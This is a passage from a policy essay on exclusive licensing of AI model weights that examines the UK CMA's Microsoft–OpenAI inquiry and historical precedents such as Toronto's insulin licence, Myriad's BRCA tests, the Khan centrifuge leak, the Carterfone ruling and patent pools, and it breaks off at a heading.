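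Exclusivity removes the checks that a second or third licensee would make for its own purposes. A large cloud company usually tests a model before putting it on sale, and its engineers may notice faults that the developer missed. Microsoft's product review of Bing was a check of this kind, though it didn't stop Sydney. The loss is probably small, because a second licensee also profits from the model and so has more reason to report a fault privately to the developer than to warn the public. It may also see very little if it only runs the model and has no right to examine or alter it.

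### Competition authorities

The CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. UK merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, the practical ability to determine it, and legal control. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, and a high degree of it, but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft had not moved up a level, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

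The CMA was also too late to review the 2019 investment, because the deadline had passed by the time the partnership mattered. Its staff had not thought the investment worth investigating earlier, because OpenAI was then selling nothing in the UK.

Exclusivity made scrutiny more likely. The CMA said that an agreement granting intellectual property rights can contribute to a finding of influence or control, particularly if the rights are exclusive. It also gave weight to the January 2025 changes, which loosened Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's computing. If the companies had kept the stricter arrangement, the CMA might have found that it could intervene.

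An authority can also obtain evidence that evaluators never see. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. It later described Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The CMA read internal documents from both companies and found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA deleted most of the details from the published version.

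Michael Wetter testified that Microsoft never rejected a request, but OpenAI may sometimes have given up without a formal refusal. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently built its product through the API instead. In late 2024 OpenAI dropped another plan, which the CMA does not identify. However, Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple, and these cases were about business, not how long to test a model.

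Safety played almost no part in the CMA's decision. It appears in OpenAI's statement that the company alone decides how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work and products. The CMA did not examine whether Microsoft's influence affected the safety work. Because it lacked jurisdiction, it also did not have to decide whether the partnership harmed competition. Critics suggested that government pressure to promote growth had influenced the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*.

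Other authorities have asked similar questions. The CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) ended a day after its formal launch, when the CMA found that the partnership did not qualify for investigation. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, but that the Commission would ask whether exclusivity clauses in their agreement could harm competitors. In the United States, FTC staff also considered in their study how such partnerships might affect competition.

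A competition authority that ignores security could make theft of model weights more likely. The CMA worried that Microsoft might deny OpenAI's models to rival cloud companies. The obvious remedy would be to make OpenAI supply those companies. If they hosted the models themselves, more organisations would hold the weights. An authority could avoid this by ordering OpenAI to let rival clouds resell API access, so their customers could use the models while the weights stayed where they were.

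## What happened when other technologies were licensed exclusively?

In 1922 an exclusive licence probably helped turn insulin from a dangerous new drug into a reliable product, but the licence lasted only a year and came with close supervision. Three other cases offer weaker support for exclusivity. The only US company selling tests for two breast cancer genes missed a whole class of mutations, designs for uranium centrifuges leaked through a subcontractor, and AT&T banned both harmful and harmless telephone equipment.

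These arrangements differ legally, but in each case someone could argue that keeping other companies out protected the public. The insulin deal was an ordinary exclusive licence, the testing company relied on patents, three governments kept the centrifuge designs secret among themselves, and AT&T controlled what customers could attach to its network.

### Insulin and the one-year licence

In January 1922 Leonard Thompson, a young diabetic close to death, received an injection of pancreas extract at Toronto General Hospital and recovered. An overdose of the extract, soon named insulin, could kill, and the first batches were hard to purify and standardise. The University of Toronto's Connaught laboratories could not make enough. According to the university, in May the discoverers recommended working with Eli Lilly, an American drug company that had offered its help the previous December.

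Lilly received exclusive rights for the United States and for Central and South America, according to the Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *The Manufacture of Insulin*. Cassier and Sinding's *Patenting in the public interest* (2008) dates the agreement to 30 May 1922 and explains that the university wanted one partner at first because it expected closer scientific cooperation. The university expected this to speed up development of a manufacturing process, standardise the drug and bring relief to patients sooner. Both sides agreed from the start that the exclusivity would last for one experimental year.

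Before drafting its own licence, the University of Toronto studied the University of Minnesota's exclusive licence to the drug company Squibb for thyroxin, a thyroid hormone. Minnesota set the price, controlled the advertising, had a right to control the factory and checked the accounts twice a year. Toronto adopted similar controls but rejected lasting exclusivity to prevent a monopoly.

Within four months, in September 1922, Lilly applied for a US patent on its improved extraction method without telling the university. The contract required Lilly to hand over foreign patents on its improvements if the university asked, but not US patents. In April 1923 the university's patent adviser warned that the application could give Lilly an absolute monopoly on American insulin, however it was made. The university asked Lilly to narrow its claims, without success, and then backed a rival application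 from a researcher in St Louis who had developed a similar method. Lilly finally gave its patent to the university. Cassier and Sinding think the company probably did so to keep the university's scientific help and avoid a public fight with the discoverers of insulin.

Lilly also tried to extend its exclusive rights. In January 1923 J. K. Lilly wrote that Toronto would get the best results by licensing one maker in each of the world's "principal countries", according to Contingent Magazine's *How To Make An Oligopoly*. The company later asked to remain the only US maker until January 1924 so that it could recover its investment and "saturate" the market. The university refused. It had already announced that other firms would get licences, and it expected competition to keep insulin cheap and available.

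The university then moved from a single partner to multiple licensees under common rules. Before granting a licence, it approved the applicant's scientific staff and inspected its plant. Applicants also had to say where they would get their pancreases and who would check for contamination. The university turned some of them down, including a Detroit company that made a different pancreatic extract and applied twice. It tested samples from licensees' batches in its own laboratory, reviewed their advertising and could challenge their prices before a panel of three auditors. In 1941 Congress made federal testing of every batch compulsory, and the law recognised tests that the university was already doing under its licences.

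It is unclear how much Lilly's exclusive year contributed. Britain's Medical Research Council, which managed the British patents, licensed several manufacturers from the outset. If British insulin had been as safe and arrived as quickly, that would suggest the exclusive year achieved little, although Britain started later and could learn from Toronto and Lilly. Exclusivity had a lasting commercial effect in America, where Lilly kept a strong advantage in know-how after its rivals entered the market.

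An extra insulin maker could harm patients by selling a bad batch, but the University of Toronto could detect that by testing a sample. An extra holder of model weights has a perfect copy from the first day, but could misuse it or let it be stolen, and testing a sample wouldn't reveal either. Toronto also had nothing to retrieve when the exclusive year ended, because it wanted Eli Lilly to keep making insulin. It had more bargaining power than an AI developer might, because it owned the key patents, could make the drug itself and had no shareholders pressing for sales. An AI developer may depend on its partner for both money and computers.

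The dispute over Lilly's patent is the closest parallel in this story to a licence to modify model weights. A partner that receives an early version of a technology may improve it, so the contract has to settle in advance who controls the improved version. Toronto's lawyers anticipated this, but their terms still left a gap in the largest market.

### BRCA tests and the mutations they missed

Harmful mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. People who know they have one can choose frequent screening or preventive surgery, so a false negative can be fatal. Myriad Genetics held the exclusive US right to test for these mutations (Science News, *Defect Detector*). In 2006 its test was the only one on sale in the country and cost about $3,000 (California Healthline, *Accuracy Questioned of Test for Genetic Mutation Linked to Breast Cancer*).

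It is reasonable to argue that a single laboratory produces higher-quality tests, because it sees every case and so gets the most practice interpreting rare mutations, and because regulators have only one place to inspect. Critics said the monopoly had slowed the development of better tests.

*Spectrum of mutations in BRCA1, BRCA2, CHEK2, and TP53* (Walsh et al., 2006) examined how much the commercial test missed. Between 2002 and 2005, the researchers enrolled one patient from each of 300 US families with at least four cases of breast or ovarian cancer, all of whom had tested negative on the commercial BRCA test. They retested these patients with several other methods, looking especially for rearrangements, in which a long stretch of a gene is missing, duplicated or moved. Ordinary sequencing often overlooks a missing stretch because the patient's other copy of the gene still gives a normal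 reading.

| Mutation found on retesting | Patients | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement of BRCA1 or BRCA2 | 35 | 12% |
| Mutation in CHEK2, another cancer gene | 14 | 5% |
| Mutation in TP53, another cancer gene | 3 | 1% |
| Any of these | 52 | 17% |

The 17% figure overstates the test's errors. A BRCA test doesn't examine CHEK2 or TP53, so 17 of the 52 patients had mutations it wasn't meant to find. The 12% figure is a fairer measure, and given the sample size, the true rate in similar families was probably between 8% and 16%. The rate would be much lower among ordinary patients, because the researchers chose families with many cases of cancer.

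Nor did the test necessarily miss 12% of carriers. The study included only people with negative results, so the share of carriers missed depends on how many others had tested positive. If *f* is the share of such families in which the commercial test found a BRCA mutation, the share of detectable carriers that it missed is

0.12 × (1 − *f*) ÷ [*f* + 0.12 × (1 − *f*)].

The test would have missed about 11% of the carriers if it had found mutations in half of these families, and about 32% if it had found them in only a fifth.

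Canada and Europe offer a rough comparison, because Myriad's exclusivity had no force there. Science News reported that European researchers had devised other BRCA tests and found mutations that Myriad's did not detect. Mary-Claire King, the University of Washington geneticist whose team did the American study, used a Dutch test kit. So the method that exposed the gap came from a place where several laboratories could work on the problem. American competitors might not have found the gap sooner, though, because they would have missed the same rearrangements if they had all sold the same kind of sequencing.

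Myriad's test already looked for five known rearrangements. In August 2006, five months after the study appeared, the company began running a broader test on patients who met its criteria for high risk, though it may have been working on this improvement before the study came out. Everyone else could add the broader test for a fee, which most insurers still did not cover in November 2011, as The Oncology Nurse's *How Comprehensive Is Comprehensive BRACAnalysis?* reported. Some patients therefore had a less complete test for years because they could not pay for the extra part and could not get it elsewhere in the United States.

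Some mutations went unnoticed for longer. *Multi-gene panel testing for hereditary cancer predisposition* describes a later study of 300 high-risk women who had tested negative. Three of them had BRCA1 mutations that earlier, less comprehensive tests had missed.

The patents did not stop King's team from doing research, but they did stop other laboratories from helping patients. The plaintiffs in *Association For Molecular Pathology v. United States Patent and Trademark Office*, a lawsuit against the patents, said in a filing that the patents prevented Harry Ostrer, who directed a large genetic testing laboratory at New York University, from offering clinical BRCA tests or even telling research subjects their own BRCA results. This is one side's account, but it describes an important limit on outside checks, since a researcher could show that the only supplier's test had a gap and still be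 unable to offer a second opinion.

It is less clear whether many patients wanted a second opinion. In 2011 Congress told the US Patent and Trademark Office to study the matter, and in 2015 the office reported finding little demand for confirmatory tests (Serebrov, 2015, *Shift in diagnostics landscape laden with far-reaching consequences*). According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the office said in the same report that nobody had studied independent second-opinion testing sufficiently. When only one company sells a test, low demand for confirmatory tests is also weak evidence that patients don't want them, since few people ask for a service that nobody offers.

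In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a company cannot patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA merely for having isolated it. Competitors then entered the market, and Myriad sued them over patent claims that the ruling had not covered, according to C-IP2, an intellectual property centre at George Mason University.

Having more laboratories offer BRCA tests creates no security risk, because a criminal gains nothing from knowing how to run one. The BRCA case therefore shows the harm of exclusivity without the main benefit claimed for exclusive licensing of weights. The harm is probably greater with weights in one respect, because keeping them secret restricts what outsiders can find out as well as what they can sell. Myriad's patents restricted what outsiders could sell, but any competent laboratory could still take a patient's blood and check Myriad's result by a different method.

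### How Khan got Urenco's centrifuge designs

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and formed a company called Urenco to do it. Urenco uses gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter, more useful atoms from the rest. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or, if run for longer, material for bombs, so the three governments kept the designs secret. The arrangement was a joint venture, but it relied on the same reasoning as an exclusive licence, that a few carefully chosen holders are safer than many.

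Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got the designs without being a Urenco employee. From 1972 to 1975 he worked at FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did centrifuge research for the Dutch side of the project. A Dutch government inquiry concluded that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge, according to a radio investigation summarized by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a website on the history of Dutch nuclear energy. FDO had developed manufacturing techniques for Urenco's centrifuges, probably including an advanced model called the 4-M.

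Khan took this knowledge back to Pakistan and led its enrichment programme. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, he confessed in February 2004 to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. One insider at a supplier contributed to nuclear programmes in at least four countries.

Theft was only part of the explanation. In *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology*, a report for Greenpeace, Boer, van der Keur and colleagues (2004) also blame deliberate and unwitting help from Khan's former teachers and colleagues. Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, but the claim is plausible because Khan had studied in Europe and knew people in the industry, and an engineer cannot learn from designs alone which alloys fail or who sells the right bearings. Khan still had to build a secret purchasing network to get the parts.

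The governments were slow to learn what had happened and even slower to disclose it. In June 1979 a British member of parliament asked whether the government was satisfied with Urenco's security checks on outside laboratories. A minister replied that the Netherlands was investigating, according to Hansard (1979), the record of parliamentary debates. In January 1980 another questioner put the delay in informing Britain at four years. The prime minister said the Dutch report examined how much Dutch officials had understood of Khan's activities, but declined to discuss its findings, according to Hansard (1980).

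Until 2005 most people assumed that Khan had taken only outdated designs. The Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade had asked whether Khan saw the 4-M centrifuge or someone else leaked it. The radio investigation then revealed that the secret Dutch report had addressed this in 1979, so the government had kept the answer from its own parliament for about 25 years. This is a reason for caution in concluding that no frontier weights have been stolen because no thefts are publicly known. The partners in a secret project may learn of a leak years late and then have reasons to keep quiet.

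Urenco's experience also shows that a count of official partners can be misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exclusive partner has a 3% yearly chance of losing a secret and shares it with four suppliers that each have a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses it in a year is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98⁴, or about 10.5%. With three partners at 3% each and no suppliers, the chance would be about 8.7%. A developer should therefore ask about a partner's contractors before assuming that having only one partner is safer.

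Copying a centrifuge is much harder than copying weights. Khan's designs were useful only to a state willing to spend years on precision manufacturing, which gave other governments time to notice suspicious purchases. A thief with stolen weights needs suitable computers, which are sold in much of the world. In this respect, a leak of weights is more dangerous than the leak of Khan's designs. But a centrifuge design stays useful for decades, as Khan's buyers showed, while a frontier model may lose most of its advantage within a year.

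### Black boxes and laser enrichment

Urenco later found a way to expand without teaching more people how to build its centrifuges. It and its partners supply them as "black boxes", which means a plant's operator receives finished, sealed machines and can run them, but does not get the designs or manufacturing know-how.

In 2005 the French nuclear company Areva wanted to replace its old enrichment plant with one that used Urenco's process. The two companies formed a separate joint venture, Enrichment Technology Company, which develops and builds the centrifuges. The treaty text in Tractatenblad (2005), the Dutch government's official treaty series, records that Areva would use the process for purposes other than making weapons-grade uranium. The three original governments wanted an agreement with France before the cooperation went ahead.

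Urenco built a large business even though access to its designs was limited. It opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010, and by the end of 2012 the company supplied nearly 30% of the world market for uranium enrichment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

Urenco is probably the most useful precedent for a developer that wants several partners, because its partners separated the right to use a machine from the knowledge needed to reproduce it. A cloud company that ran a model inside tamper-resistant hardware would be in a similar position to the operator of a black-box plant. But the seal on a model has to be much stronger, because someone who broke into the hardware could leave with a complete working copy of the model, while someone who broke open a sealed centrifuge would still have to work out how to manufacture it.

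The dispute over SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, was about whether anyone should be licensed to use it at all. The Australian company Silex Systems developed the method and in 2006 gave General Electric exclusive rights to commercialise it. Supporters could point to tight control, since the technology was classified and a single large American company held the licence. Opponents worried that a laser plant could be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less electricity, which would make a secret one harder to detect.

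The American Physical Society asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require an assessment of proliferation risks before licensing any new uranium enrichment plant. The commission refused, saying its existing rules already protected sensitive technology. In 2012 it licensed a commercial laser enrichment plant in North Carolina, which General Electric never built.

Critics also worried that a successful commercial plant, even if its design never leaked, would show other countries that laser enrichment was practical and encourage them to invest in it. An exclusive licence cannot prevent this, because the plant's success is itself the evidence. Similarly, when a developer shows that a frontier model can do something new, its rivals learn that the research is worth funding, even if nobody outside the company ever sees the weights.

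### AT&T and the Carterfone

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran almost all of the US long-distance telephone network and most local service. It banned customers from connecting any device that a telephone company had not supplied, and it could cut off those who disobeyed. The safety argument was that telephones send electrical signals into a shared network, so a faulty one could injure a repair worker or spoil other people's calls.

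AT&T's ban on outside attachments to its telephones covered even harmless ones, such as the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear. In 1956 a federal appeals court rejected the ban on the Hush-A-Phone, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T revised its rules but kept most of the restrictions.

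The Carterfone, invented by Thomas Carter, linked telephones to two-way radios. An operator placed a telephone handset on the device's cradle, and a circuit switched on the radio transmitter whenever the person on the telephone spoke. The device had no wired connection to AT&T's network. Carter sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned customers not to use them.

AT&T argued that it needed absolute control of every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for the whole. It said that if other companies supplied equipment, nobody would be fully responsible for failures, and those companies would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. The Federal Communications Commission rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). It found that the Carterfone did not harm the system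 and that AT&T's ban on outside devices was unlawful because it covered harmless and harmful devices alike. AT&T could still block equipment that caused actual harm, and could set reasonable technical standards.

AT&T responded with a compromise that kept it in control of connections to its network. Customers could buy equipment elsewhere, but they had to connect it through a protective device that AT&T supplied, installed and charged for. By AT&T's own account, its staff had thought technical standards for outside equipment were feasible, but feared that enforcing them against competitors would raise antitrust problems.

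The FCC then asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the technical question. Its panel of 15 included one member from AT&T and another from AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories. The panel's report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), supported AT&T's claim that uncontrolled connection would be harmful, since it could expose workers and equipment to dangerous voltages and degrade service for other customers. But it found that this could be adequately prevented either by AT&T's protective device or by a set of common standards with properly enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. The panel saw no technical reason why either should hold back innovation much, and left the choice to people who could weigh the economic effects.

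Evidence from use was less alarming than AT&T's warnings. In 1973 state regulators reviewed 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' own equipment had reduced the quality of service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between that equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. A list of problem cases can't show much without a comparison of failure rates, because the telephone companies' equipment breaks down too.

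The danger was real, though. The same history describes a battery-powered answering machine, made by Phonemate, that regulators assumed was harmless but that had a design fault that could have harmed the network in some circumstances. The companies resolved the problem by adding protective circuitry to every machine, which also showed that a manufacturer could build the protection into its own product.

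In 1975 the FCC decided to replace the compulsory protective devices with registration. A manufacturer could register a type of equipment by showing that it met the technical specifications, and customers could then plug it in directly. Unregistered equipment could still connect through a protective device. The rules also applied to the telephone companies' own equipment, though almost everything they already had in use was exempt. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the scheme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

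One judge dissented, mainly over cost. AT&T's companies estimated that registration would cost them $94 million in the first year, and state regulators had projected that freer connection would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. High equipment prices for businesses had helped keep home telephone bills down, and competition threatened that subsidy. The judge did not vouch for the figures but thought the FCC should have examined them first. The objection was fair, but it concerned who would pay for the telephone system and was not evidence that outside equipment was unsafe.

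A jury later found that AT&T had used the protective devices to keep competitors out. In *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), the Second Circuit appeals court upheld awards of more than $90 million, before tripling, to a rival manufacturer. AT&T conceded that it had lacked statistically meaningful data on harm to the network while it required the devices. The court had to read the evidence in the rival's favour, so its account may be somewhat harsh on AT&T. But the case shows how a company can use a real technical risk to defend a restriction much broader than the risk requires.

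Telephone makers needed permission to connect to AT&T's network but didn't need a copy of it, so their closest equivalent in AI is a company that builds a product on API access without receiving the weights. Electrical faults are also easier to test for than misuse, because a voltage limit stays the same from year to year, while people who attack a model look for whatever its last test missed. And a developer can't disconnect a stolen model the way AT&T could disconnect a faulty telephone.

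### What the cases suggest for weights

Four cases are too few to establish how often exclusivity helps or harms safety. Even if they were a random sample and exclusivity had helped in exactly two, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The sample is not random, because people remember Khan and the Carterfone for what went wrong, and courts don't write judgments about exclusive licences that worked without dispute. The cases are more useful for identifying mechanisms that a contract for weights could encourage or prevent.

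| Mechanism | Evidence | How well it carries over to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary exclusivity | Insulin | Partly: the contract can end on time, but the partner may keep a copy |
| Leaks through suppliers | Urenco and Khan | Well: weights are easier to copy than centrifuges |
| Errors that the only supplier misses | BRCA tests | Well for faults in a model, though more testers need not mean more holders |
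| Certification instead of exclusivity | Insulin and telephones | Well for products built on API access, less well for copies of the weights |

Temporary exclusivity worked for insulin partly because the University of Toronto set the end date before Eli Lilly had any bargaining power, and then refused to move it. A model developer could do the same, but open-weight models catch up so quickly that a one-year exclusive licence could cover most of the period when exclusivity matters. A licence meant only to get a new model safely into service might need to last just a few weeks.

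To guard against leaks through suppliers, a licence should cover everyone who can access the weights, including contractors and maintenance firms. It could require the partner to name them, limit what each one sees and report a suspected breach immediately. Urenco's partners eventually went further and withheld their centrifuge designs even from the people who ran the machines.

Missed errors are a reason to give outsiders the right to test a model and a separate right to act on what they find. With the BRCA genes, American researchers could test but could not act on their findings. For a model, the right to act would include publishing the fault, warning customers and getting every company that hosts the model to correct it.

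Certification replaced exclusivity in two of the four cases, once there were standards and a body to enforce them. The change took about a year in Toronto. American telephone users waited nearly nine years from the Carterfone decision until a court upheld registration, partly because the company with the most technical knowledge profited from delay. A developer or regulator could likewise let any cloud company that passed the same security inspection host a model. That would be fairer than choosing a partner for its money, and it might keep out a careless host. But every certified host would still hold another copy of the weights, so certification can reduce the risk each host adds, not eliminate it.

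## What do patent pools show about sharing instead?

Patent pools work best when they combine patents that are all needed for the same product and license them to anyone who qualifies. Pools among rivals have often slowed innovation, and the US government accused carmakers of using one such arrangement to delay smog controls. For AI, this history favours sharing safety methods, tests and warnings about attackers. It gives little support for sharing weights, because patents rarely stop a developer from releasing a model, and attackers could steal the weights from any company that received them.

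### How a pool works

Several companies may each own a patent on part of the same product, so none of them can make it without infringing the others' patents. In a patent pool, they license their patents as a package to one another and sometimes to outsiders.

The main economic argument for a pool is that it can lower prices and still leave its members better off. Suppose four companies each own one patent that a machine needs. Manufacturers would make 1,000 machines if the patents were free, and ten fewer for every dollar of total fees per machine. If each owner sets its own fee, each charges $20 per machine, because it ignores the sales the other three lose when it raises its fee. The total is $80, manufacturers make 200 machines, and each owner earns $4,000. A pool would charge $50 for all four patents. Manufacturers would then make 500 machines, and each owner would earn $6,250.

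This works only if the patents are complements, so that a manufacturer needs all of them. If any one of the four were enough on its own, the owners would compete and push the fee towards zero, and a pool would raise it to $50. Since 1995, US antitrust guidelines have therefore allowed pools of complementary patents that are necessary for a particular technology.

Members must agree on how to divide the fees, for example equally or by the number of patents each contributes. Many pools also have a grant-back clause, which obliges members to license their later improvements to the pool. This stops a member from using a new patent to block the rest, but it also makes a company that pays for research share the results with its rivals. One historian of patents thought that the US aircraft pool of 1917 had removed each member's incentive to make basic inventions.

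Who a pool chooses to license probably matters most to outsiders. An open pool licenses every qualified applicant on published terms. A closed pool serves its members, who can refuse outsiders, charge them more or jointly sue them. By the early 1940s, a closed pool in the American glass industry held more than 600 patents on machines that made 94% of the country's glass containers. It set production quotas and stopped licensees from adopting competing technology.

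### Sewing machines

The first US pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, lasted from 1856 to 1877. It covered nine patents needed to build an up-to-date machine, and the fees for them fell, as the theory predicts. But members paid less than other manufacturers and had less reason to fear a lawsuit.

Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, concluded that the sewing machine patent pool appears to have discouraged innovation, especially among its own members. Besides counting patents, they looked at how many stitches a minute the machines could sew, which measures progress more directly.

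Some inventors switched to a worse technology. The pool's patents gave its members a dominant position in lockstitch machines. A lockstitch is stronger and less likely to unravel than the main alternative, the chain stitch. Merges (2015), a law professor at Berkeley, writes that lockstitch patents fell drastically after 1856 while chain-stitch patents rose. Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent pools and innovation in substitute technologies*, attribute the shift to the higher fees and greater risk of lawsuits that outsiders faced if they used the pool's technology.

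This evidence comes from one pool in one industry, and the Civil War broke out five years after the pool formed. Comparing the two stitches also exaggerates the loss, because an inventor who switches from one to the other lowers the first count and raises the second.

### Twenty pools under the New Deal

In the 1930s the US government tolerated patent pools it would have challenged in other decades, because it hoped they would help the economy recover from the Depression. Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, used this period to study 20 pools in 20 industries, from Phillips screws to furniture covers.

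The patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, and 433 of these contained at least one pool patent. Lampe and Moser compared them with 828 subclasses that patent examiners had marked as closely related but contained no pool patents. The two groups followed similar trends until the pools formed. The table gives the average number of patent applications per subclass per year.

| Subclasses | Before the pool | After the pool |
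|---|---|---|
| One pool patent | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| Several pool patents, all from one company | 2.93 | 2.80 |
| Pool patents from several companies | 4.20 | 2.60 |
| Comparison group | 2.70 | 2.94 |

Patent applications fell sharply only in subclasses where the pool had combined the patents of different companies. They dropped by 1.60 a year while the comparison group gained 0.24, a relative fall of 1.84. Controlling for year and subclass, Lampe and Moser estimate a fall of 1.89, about 56% of the average for these subclasses. They found no statistically significant fall where a single company had owned all the pool patents.

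Across all the pools, each additional pool patent in a subclass was associated with about 14% fewer patent applications, a figure repeated in the published version of the study (Lampe and Moser 2016). Weighting patents by later citations lowers the estimate to about 11%, and using a different statistical model lowers it to just under 9%. The decline grew from an average of 9% in the first five years to 17% after that.

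Outsiders filed about 97% of the patents, and leaving out the members' own patents barely changed the result. The pools therefore seem to have discouraged other companies, and court records suggest they did so by suing them. Two makers of furniture covers filed their first lawsuit nine days after forming a pool in 1938 and had sued four competitors by 1941. A pool for hydraulic oil pumps sued a company that tried to enter the market with a cheaper, better pump.

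The best-documented case is colour film. In the early 1930s Technicolor dominated high-quality colour with a costly process that ran three strips of film through a special camera. Technicolor and Kodak were each developing a single-strip film for ordinary cameras. In 1934 they pooled their patents, Kodak agreed not to process wide single-strip film commercially, and the research slowed. The government sued in 1947. Kodak spent more than $3 million on colour film research in 1948, compared with $15 million from 1921 to 1948, and introduced a professional single-strip film in 1950. The share of American films shot in colour rose from 20% in 1950 to 58% in 1954, though competition from television probably also pushed studios towards colour.

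These results describe pools that formed when antitrust enforcement was weak, so they are weaker evidence about pools that regulators vet. The sample probably also leans towards the worst pools, because Lampe and Moser needed lists of each pool's patents, and for at least 15 of the 20 pools those lists came from the records of court cases the government brought. Studies of other pools have had mixed results. One found signs of more innovation in compact discs, and another found a modest rise in new entrants after companies pooled patents for open-source software, but optical disc drives showed a decline much like the one in sewing machines.

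### The carmakers' smog agreement

In the early 1950s researchers identified cars as a major source of smog. On 1 July 1955 the US carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement on pollution controls, which in effect created a closed pool. They agreed to exchange technical data through a committee of their trade association. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), they also agreed that none of them would publish development data or offer a finished device to the public without the consent of all the others.

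In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and the association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. TIME reported that the suit focused on a device, developed by General Motors, that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The carmakers fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onwards, but the government said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. The government also said they had wrongly claimed that the technology did not exist to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and had relented only because outside companies developed similar devices. It further alleged that they had used the agreement to limit what they would pay for outsiders' patents.

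The carmakers denied everything. Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government said it wanted.

A grand jury investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment, and the parties settled in October 1969, so the evidence was never tested at trial. Several states, cities and counties asked the court either to force a trial or to make the carmakers admit liability, which would have helped them claim damages. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (affirmed 1970), the federal district court refused to let them intervene, noting that the carmakers would not settle on those terms. The settlement barred the companies from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from sharing confidential information about them. It also stopped the companies from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the judge's later order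 on the settlement, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (Curtis, 1981).

Many states and cities sued separately, asking the court to make the carmakers fit the missing devices to older cars at their own expense. Judge Manuel Real dismissed these claims in 1973. He assumed for the sake of argument that the carmakers had agreed to delay, but held that antitrust law protects competition and cannot be used to clean the air. Real called the companies' joint efforts "less than spectacular" but said that the cross-licence itself was not illegal.

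It therefore remains unproven that the agreement delayed safer cars, but its terms show how it could have. A company that fitted a device early would have raised its own costs and made its rivals look negligent, so the rivals had reason to withhold their consent. The companies could have shared everything they learned without giving each other this veto.

The settlement may have overcorrected, because a ban on sharing confidential information also stops companies from solving a safety problem together. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced the settlement's terms with narrower ones in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). The carmakers could now do lawful joint research, but still could not agree to delay devices or to coordinate installation dates. They had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement that restricted publicity about their research.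 They also had to license the patents from the old agreement to anyone, royalty-free, and give the Environmental Protection Agency technical reports they had exchanged. These terms expired after five years.

### The Medicines Patent Pool

The Medicines Patent Pool is much more open. The global health agency Unitaid set it up in 2010 to get cheaper drugs to poorer countries. Drug companies voluntarily license their patents to the pool, which licenses them to generic drug makers. The pool began with HIV drugs and later added drugs for hepatitis C and tuberculosis.

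Each licence lists the countries where the generic maker can sell, so a drug company can help patients in poorer countries while keeping its high prices in richer ones. People in unlisted countries may get no benefit. The pool also requires quality approval, normally from the World Health Organization's programme for checking medicines or a strict national regulator. In 2018 the pool reported that its licences for adult HIV drugs covered 87 to 91% of people with HIV in developing countries. That figure counts people with HIV in the countries where generic companies were allowed to sell, whether or not they got the drugs.

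Galasso and Schankerman (2024), in *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries*, found a large and immediate increase in licensing when a patent entered the pool. The number of companies selling the drug and the volume they sold also rose, but by much less. They attribute the gap to geographic bundling. A licence covers many countries at once, so a generic company often receives rights in places where it has no plans to sell. An earlier version of the paper found that the pool had an especially large effect in small countries outside sub-Saharan Africa, which makes sense if negotiating a separate licence for a small market is rarely worthwhile.

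The pool does not seem to have discouraged research. A researcher who analyzed HIV drugs concluded in The Conversation that the pool widened access to generics without weakening incentives to innovate, and that companies outside it went on to test the drugs in new combinations and new groups of patients. The difference from the New Deal pools is plausible because the drug companies gave up little income in the listed countries and did not use the pool to sue newcomers.

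### Would a pool suit weights?

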